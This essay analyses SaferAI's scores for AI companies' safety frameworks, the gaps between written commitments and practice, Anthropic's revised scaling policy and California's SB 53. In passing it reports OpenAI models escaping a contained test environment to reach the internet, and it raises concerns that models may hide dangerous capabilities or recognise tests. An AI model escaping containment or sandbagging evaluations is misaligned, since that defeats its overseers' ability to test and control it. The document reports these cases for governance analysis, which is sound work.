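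The correction affects one of the main arguments about the industry. The wrong figure put the best existing provisions in risk analysis and evaluation only 11 points above the median, which suggested that companies had almost nothing to learn from each other. The corrected gap of 22 points is still much smaller than the 55-point gap in governance, but companies could improve more by copying each other than the first figure implied.

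### Meta and Google DeepMind in other ratings

SaferAI scores Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). According to Stelling and colleagues, AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two projects use different scales, so Google DeepMind's two 20% scores can't be compared directly, but the gap between the companies differs strikingly. Google DeepMind has four times Meta's score in AI Lab Watch's rating and is nearly level with Meta in SaferAI's.

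Stelling and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each project counts. They score only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other ratings include safety research and reports on particular models. They consider Meta's framework more explicit about risk modelling and post-release monitoring than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

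The difference in scope probably explains much of the disagreement. Google DeepMind similarly complained that SaferAI's July 2025 ratings didn't take all of the company's safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

The wording is a weaker explanation because Meta had already overtaken Google DeepMind by July, as Semafor reported at the time. The phrase that Stelling and colleagues quote first appeared in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. The previous version said that safety cases "will be updated".

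A change in SaferAI's method also contributed to that change of places. In October 2024, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score. SaferAI used all public documents in the first round and only the frameworks in the second, though Semafor describes the two rounds as the same analysis. Meta hadn't published a framework in time for the first round, so it gained from writing one. It may also have gained from the new rule, because Google DeepMind got no credit for its other publications.

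Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's current results is also less than a point. Meta gains about 2.7 points from risk modelling but loses 2.5 on covering known risks. Google DeepMind would be ahead if risk treatment counted for more than about a third of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, so the result is better described as a tie.

The frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index is a closer comparison because it uses SaferAI's four dimensions. In Summer 2026, its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI had ordered the two companies differently. The reviewers had newer documents and evidence from outside the frameworks, so the difference doesn't show that SaferAI was wrong. Among the five companies that both ratings cover, the other nine pairs are in the same order.

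### SaferAI's other roles

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then ranked it third of twelve, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. SaferAI's involvement could matter even if its graders did not favour G42, because people who know a checklist's criteria are likely to help write a text that meets them. G42's highest governance marks, such as 90% for its management committee and for external audit, are for the kind of specific commitment that scores well under the criteria.

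There's little outside evidence on whether G42 deserves its place. The AI Safety Index doesn't cover the company, and METR's survey covers it but doesn't include scores. The differences between SaferAI's two sets of marks don't suggest favouritism, since G42's governance score is 42% in the full table and 38% in the current results. Leaving G42 out would keep the overall median at 18% and lower the peer ceiling from 54% to about 52%, so the findings about the industry don't depend on G42.

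People from SaferAI also contributed to other work that reached similar conclusions. Three of them co-wrote the Oxford Martin memo, which has 23 authors and found that developers rarely connect thresholds to likelihood and severity. Malcolm Murray, who worked on SaferAI's assessment, is also an author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which noted the lack of quantitative risk thresholds. The AI Safety Index took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI. Agreement among these four works is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced them.

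This doesn't make their conclusions wrong. The Oxford memo has 20 other authors, and the index's reviewers gave their own grades. Some support also comes from organisations with no evident tie to SaferAI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found Anthropic's early thresholds too vague to verify, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that companies managed risk ad hoc.

### Findings that hold up

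The most reliable findings are about things that no company has written. All twelve companies got 0% for stating a risk tolerance as probability times severity, both in the full table and in the current results. They also all got 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, as did the five companies on the July 2025 sheet. No company has ever scored more than 10% on searching for unknown risks before release. Changing the weights wouldn't affect these scores, and a grader who was one step more generous would still give only 10% or 25%. Readers can check these findings by looking for a counterexample in about 100 pages of text.

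Anthropic and OpenAI probably had the most developed frameworks of the twelve by SaferAI's criteria. One of them comes first under any weighting of the four dimensions, and they take the top two places in both sets of marks. The index's reviewers also put them ahead of the other companies that both projects cover.

The size of the scores is less certain. Every company falls well short of SaferAI's benchmark, but how strict the graders are largely determines whether the best one gets a third of the marks or half. The large gap in governance remains when G42 is excluded, but nobody has checked whether different graders would also find it.

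Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Meta's lead over Google DeepMind are too small to mean anything, and G42's third place depends on how much weight governance is given. Changes in a company's percentage between SaferAI's editions aren't evidence of progress or decline unless someone has scored both texts the same way.

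## What a score says about actual risk management

A score can be stable and still be a poor guide to how a company manages risk. SaferAI's graders assessed what developers had written, but a company may do more or less than its framework says. Companies also keep rewriting their frameworks, and a lower score for a new version doesn't necessarily mean the company has become less careful.

### Promises that companies don't keep

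xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. It had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues mention this case as a limitation of their own method. They still gave xAI 75% for committing to publish its risk assessments, the joint highest mark on that criterion, because they take each commitment at face value.

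xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left these thresholds out of the final version, which it published a month after it released the model. Someone who read only the final text wouldn't know that xAI had ever proposed them, let alone that one of its models had crossed them.

A score can also understate how well a company manages risk, since one with good internal practices may publish very little about them. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose criteria covering things they think developers should document publicly. That is a good reason to use the scores to judge whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments, but a weaker reason to use them to judge how likely the company is to cause harm.

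The graders also can't tell how well a developer carries out its commitments. A developer could get a high mark for promising an external audit, then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

The Future of Life Institute also concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. It found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

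### What an aviation assessor would check

The four grades that aviation assessors use (present, suitable, operating and effective) address this problem, because the last two depend on practice. Suppose a developer promises to publish its test results for every new model. An assessor could check whether the promise is operating by looking for the published results for the company's last five releases. The promise is effective if publication has made a difference, for example because an outsider found a flaw in a test and the company fixed it.

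Outsiders can sometimes check, without inside access, whether a company is carrying out a commitment. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such check by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on AI safety frameworks. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

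OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, so the older tests couldn't fully replace the missing tiers.

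The table checks four commitments against the grades of operating and effective.

| Commitment | Is it operating? | Is it effective? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: share evaluation results | Not when it released Grok 4 | No evidence |
| OpenAI: assign risk tiers to new models | No published tiers for three releases | No evidence |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, it published one in August 2026 | Unclear whether the reports change its decisions |
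| Anthropic: find jailbreaks at least as well as its outside testers do | Yes, it reported success in October 2026 | Some evidence, from Anthropic's own comparison |

The fourth commitment comes from a list of public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties it ran between April and September, which rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The company reported reaching the goal almost three months early. This is closer to evidence of effectiveness than anything in a framework, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

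A company's score also depends on which document SaferAI grades. For OpenAI, it scored the Preparedness Framework. For Anthropic, it chose the Responsible Scaling Policy over a separate legal compliance document because the policy was more comprehensive. That choice suits a study of risk management, but the score may leave out the promises a court is most likely to enforce.

### Do better scores go with less harm?

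Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI could become substantially safer if typical frameworks improved to the peer ceiling, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They don't test this assumption, and doing so would be hard. With only twelve companies, the correlation between scores and some measure of harm would have to be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a weaker but real correlation could go undetected.

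Simply comparing framework scores with reported incidents could give the wrong answer. Companies with good frameworks often have very capable models, which can do more damage, and they may disclose more of what goes wrong. OpenAI, which came second in SaferAI's ranking, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. A company with weaker models and a worse framework might have had no such incident to report.

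Aviation regulators would have a similar problem checking whether their ratings predict accidents. Suppose there is one serious accident per million flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would have one every ten years on average, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about its safety from a few years without an accident. More common events, such as near misses, could tell the regulator more. For AI developers, comparable events might include successful jailbreaks, skipped tests and safeguards that failed in use, but all the companies would have to count them the same way.

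### How xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks

xAI's weaker wording of August 2025, with "may" in place of "would" in many commitments, cost it marks on third-party verification of safeguards, third-party replication of tests, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing.

Google DeepMind made more varied changes when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0:

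| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Draws on misuse incidents, continued testing and updated threat models, among other things | "Post-market monitoring", without details |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One, with a shared definition |
| Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
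| Competitors' models | No provision | Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models |

Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks for its thresholds, risk tolerance and monitoring, but the Future of Life Institute credited the company's updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. The updated framework thus covers more risks but describes some of them less precisely.

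These lower marks show that outsiders have less to check, but not necessarily that the companies do less. Google DeepMind might have learned that its numerical thresholds were badly chosen, or moved the details to an internal document. xAI had recently released a model without a model card, so "may" could describe its practice more accurately. Neither company gave clear reasons for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned something, became more candid or lowered its standards.

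### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), released in February 2026, no longer promised that the company would pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The policy explains the change by arguing that the overall risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

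Anthropic therefore split its old commitments into two groups. It still promises some safeguards regardless of what others do, including its existing protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons. It now presents more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop theft by states, as recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also added Risk Reports, in which it has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misaligned models, then lists the argument's limitations. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

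SaferAI's published scores for Anthropic cover only version 2.2 of its policy. The next table uses those scores to illustrate how SaferAI's criteria might apply to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, from July 2026.

| What SaferAI looks for | What Anthropic changed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to pause if safeguards fall short | Now applies in only two situations | Down |
| Safeguards defined before models need them | No defined safety levels for future models | Down |
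| A fixed testing schedule | Regular Risk Reports, but no tests triggered by a set increase in computing power | Down from 100% |
| Coverage of known risks | Radiological and nuclear weapons removed; sabotage by AI systems added | Unclear |
| External audit | Outsiders review the reasoning in some Risk Reports, not only compliance with procedures | Up from 75% |
| No interference with outsiders' findings | Reviewers may publish criticism of Anthropic, but not confidential information | Up from 0% |
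| An oversight body outside the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers | Up from 75% |

The likely gains are small. Raising the marks for external audit and the trust from 75% to 90% would add about 0.4 points each to the overall score, and full marks for non-interference would add less than 0.2. Lowering the mark for the testing schedule from 100% to 50% would subtract about 0.6 points, and any losses on pausing and future safeguards would add to that. The total would probably fall, even though Anthropic had moved towards one of the commitments that all twelve developers lacked.

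The new rights for outsiders are also narrower than they look. Anthropic has to commission an external review only if a report covers extremely capable models and omits important information from the public version, or if the trust asks for one. Version 3.4 does fix one problem in the old policy by letting staff choose to report a breach to someone other than the officer who approves releases.

Anthropic still promises to delay if necessary in two situations. In one, it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Neither covers what is probably the most worrying case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

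On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the old commitment, Anthropic announced that it had nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Under SaferAI's method, Anthropic would get no credit for being willing. But a written commitment would have let outsiders check when the pause should begin and what has to happen before it ends.

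The Future of Life Institute found in Summer 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a coordinated pause. The institute notes that this would require companies in several countries to stop at the same time, and that no company has committed to going first.

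### The case for flexible commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, thinks firm promises about future models can make a company less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes the old policy's effects inside the company.

Karnofsky considers the policy's effect on jailbreaks a partial success. Anthropic had promised strong safeguards against people using its models to make weapons. This goal was ambitious but achievable, and many teams had to cooperate to build the safeguards. Karnofsky believes the teams would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy.

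For more capable models, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by states. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this within a couple of years only by pausing or by slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold would have forced the company to do one or the other. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were not that capable, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. If he is right, a strict promise can distort the risk assessment that triggers it.

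He also worries that staff will follow the letter of a requirement they find unreasonable and ignore its purpose. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy provides some evidence for this concern. The first version required tests every three months, but Anthropic found that teams were focusing on testing often instead of thoroughly, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 and acknowledges that it has been difficult to define.

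The standards that SaferAI borrowed from other industries may therefore be too demanding for a single company acting alone. The FAA's limits apply to every aircraft manufacturer, so a company that meets them doesn't lose business to one that ignores them, but AI developers don't have this protection. When SaferAI marks a developer down for not committing to an absolute limit on risk, it is asking the company to do voluntarily what a regulator requires of all aircraft manufacturers.

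### The case for commitments that outsiders can check

Stelling and colleagues want firm commitments in advance, partly because AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests and competition might push companies to put speed before safety. A company that waits until a dangerous model exists before deciding what to do will decide when it has the most to gain from a lenient answer.

Karnofsky accepts that giving a company the flexibility to do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He answers that outsiders can compare the quality of companies' actual Risk Reports and safety goals. This would work best if other companies published them too, and if readers could see enough to judge them.

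In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund narrowly side with Anthropic on dropping its commitment to pause. They were initially rather negative, because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and because an actual pause would have sent a much stronger warning than a report could. But they thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old policy. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind, used an exception and argued that its models added little risk, or admitted that it would not keep the promise. They prefer the third option.

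They still criticize Anthropic, however. In most cases, the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Other developers might copy its weaker commitments but not its new reports. And if Anthropic believes the problem is that companies can't act alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had committed not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

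Both sides could probably accept firmer commitments about procedure. Nobody can be sure which safeguards models will need in two years, but a company can already decide who must approve a model's release and what it will publish. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of safety staff, or require its board to approve any model above a certain capability level. Karnofsky's objections therefore apply most to the criteria for thresholds and future safeguards, and least to those for governance.

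### Risk compared with what?

The sharpest disagreement is about marginal risk. Suppose five companies have released equally capable models, which together create a 2% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. An attacker needs only one model, so if any one company withdrew its own, the attacker would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk was close to zero, even though the risk would not exist without the five models.

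In this example, a company that judges itself only by marginal risk would always go ahead, while one that followed an absolute limit on its own would withdraw its model without making anyone safer. Only a rule that applied to all five companies would reduce the risk, which is why Anthropic now recommends that third parties oversee every frontier developer.

Companies have gradually given themselves more room to use the argument. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Both versions started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax, while version 3 starts from weaker ones that Anthropic strengthens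 if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Other companies have similar provisions. Google DeepMind compares some capabilities with those of widely available models, and Meta's "critical" level applies only if its model uniquely enables an attack.

Anthropic has added some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If it believes that the industry is creating high risk and relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and report what it did to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

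This seems better than a silent exception. Readers would at least learn that Anthropic considered the total risk high, whereas a company that reported only its marginal risk could describe the same situation as safe. SaferAI could grade whether a company reports both total and marginal risk, instead of only marking it down for considering competitors.

### Do companies respond to scores?

Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve, and cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Karnofsky's account supports part of this, though it concerns a company's own public goals rather than grades from outsiders. He thinks that most of the old policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that leaders had publicly committed to a goal. When staff considered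 weakening a safeguard, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

The grades have shown little improvement so far. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, only Meta got a better overall grade, while four got worse grades and three stayed the same. Grading may still have had an effect, because the companies might have done even worse without it, and the institute added two indicators about harm and military use. Several companies published fuller frameworks in the same period, but the grades may have had little to do with it, because legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching.

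Companies can also improve their scores without improving their safety. A developer could gain points by rewording its framework to fit SaferAI's checklists and changing "may" to "will" throughout, without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to protect or improve their reputations.

Even an insincere promise can be useful, though. The Midas Project could point to OpenAI's missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them. If graders also checked whether companies kept their promises, and published the result with the score, companies would gain less from making promises they didn't intend to keep.

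### When promises become enforceable

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise them for breaking their own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". SaferAI gives a precise commitment more marks than a vague one, but a court could also more easily tell when a company has broken it.

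The maximum financial penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. If a court treated each of OpenAI's three releases as one violation, it could impose at most $3 million. Bad publicity might matter more. Stelling and colleagues note that it's still legally unclear what counts as a violation, which may make cautious lawyers prefer vague wording.

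There is no clear evidence yet that companies have promised less because of the law. Some have written separate documents for it, and Anthropic says in its policy that it will address further legal requirements elsewhere. A company could use this arrangement to keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable text. But OpenAI promised risk tiers for loss of control in its legal document, and according to the Midas Project, its voluntary document has no equivalent.

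Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. The law is also limited in scope. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that it didn't cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake.

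California is still working out how to apply SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The state has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also needs to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims. On 18 November, California released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

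The choices could have effects well beyond California. Similar laws in New York and Illinois also cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such laws, shaped by governments and companies together. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. A company that weakens its framework may therefore make a strong law harder to pass later. A gap analysis can help lawmakers by showing which good practices at least one company has already promised.

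The incentive to promise less depends mostly on how much detail California requires. A company can lower its legal risk by removing specific commitments from its framework if the state accepts vague ones. But if the state requires every framework to name, for example, who can stop a release and which results the company will publish, the company can't avoid those commitments by leaving them out, and outsiders can check each release against them.
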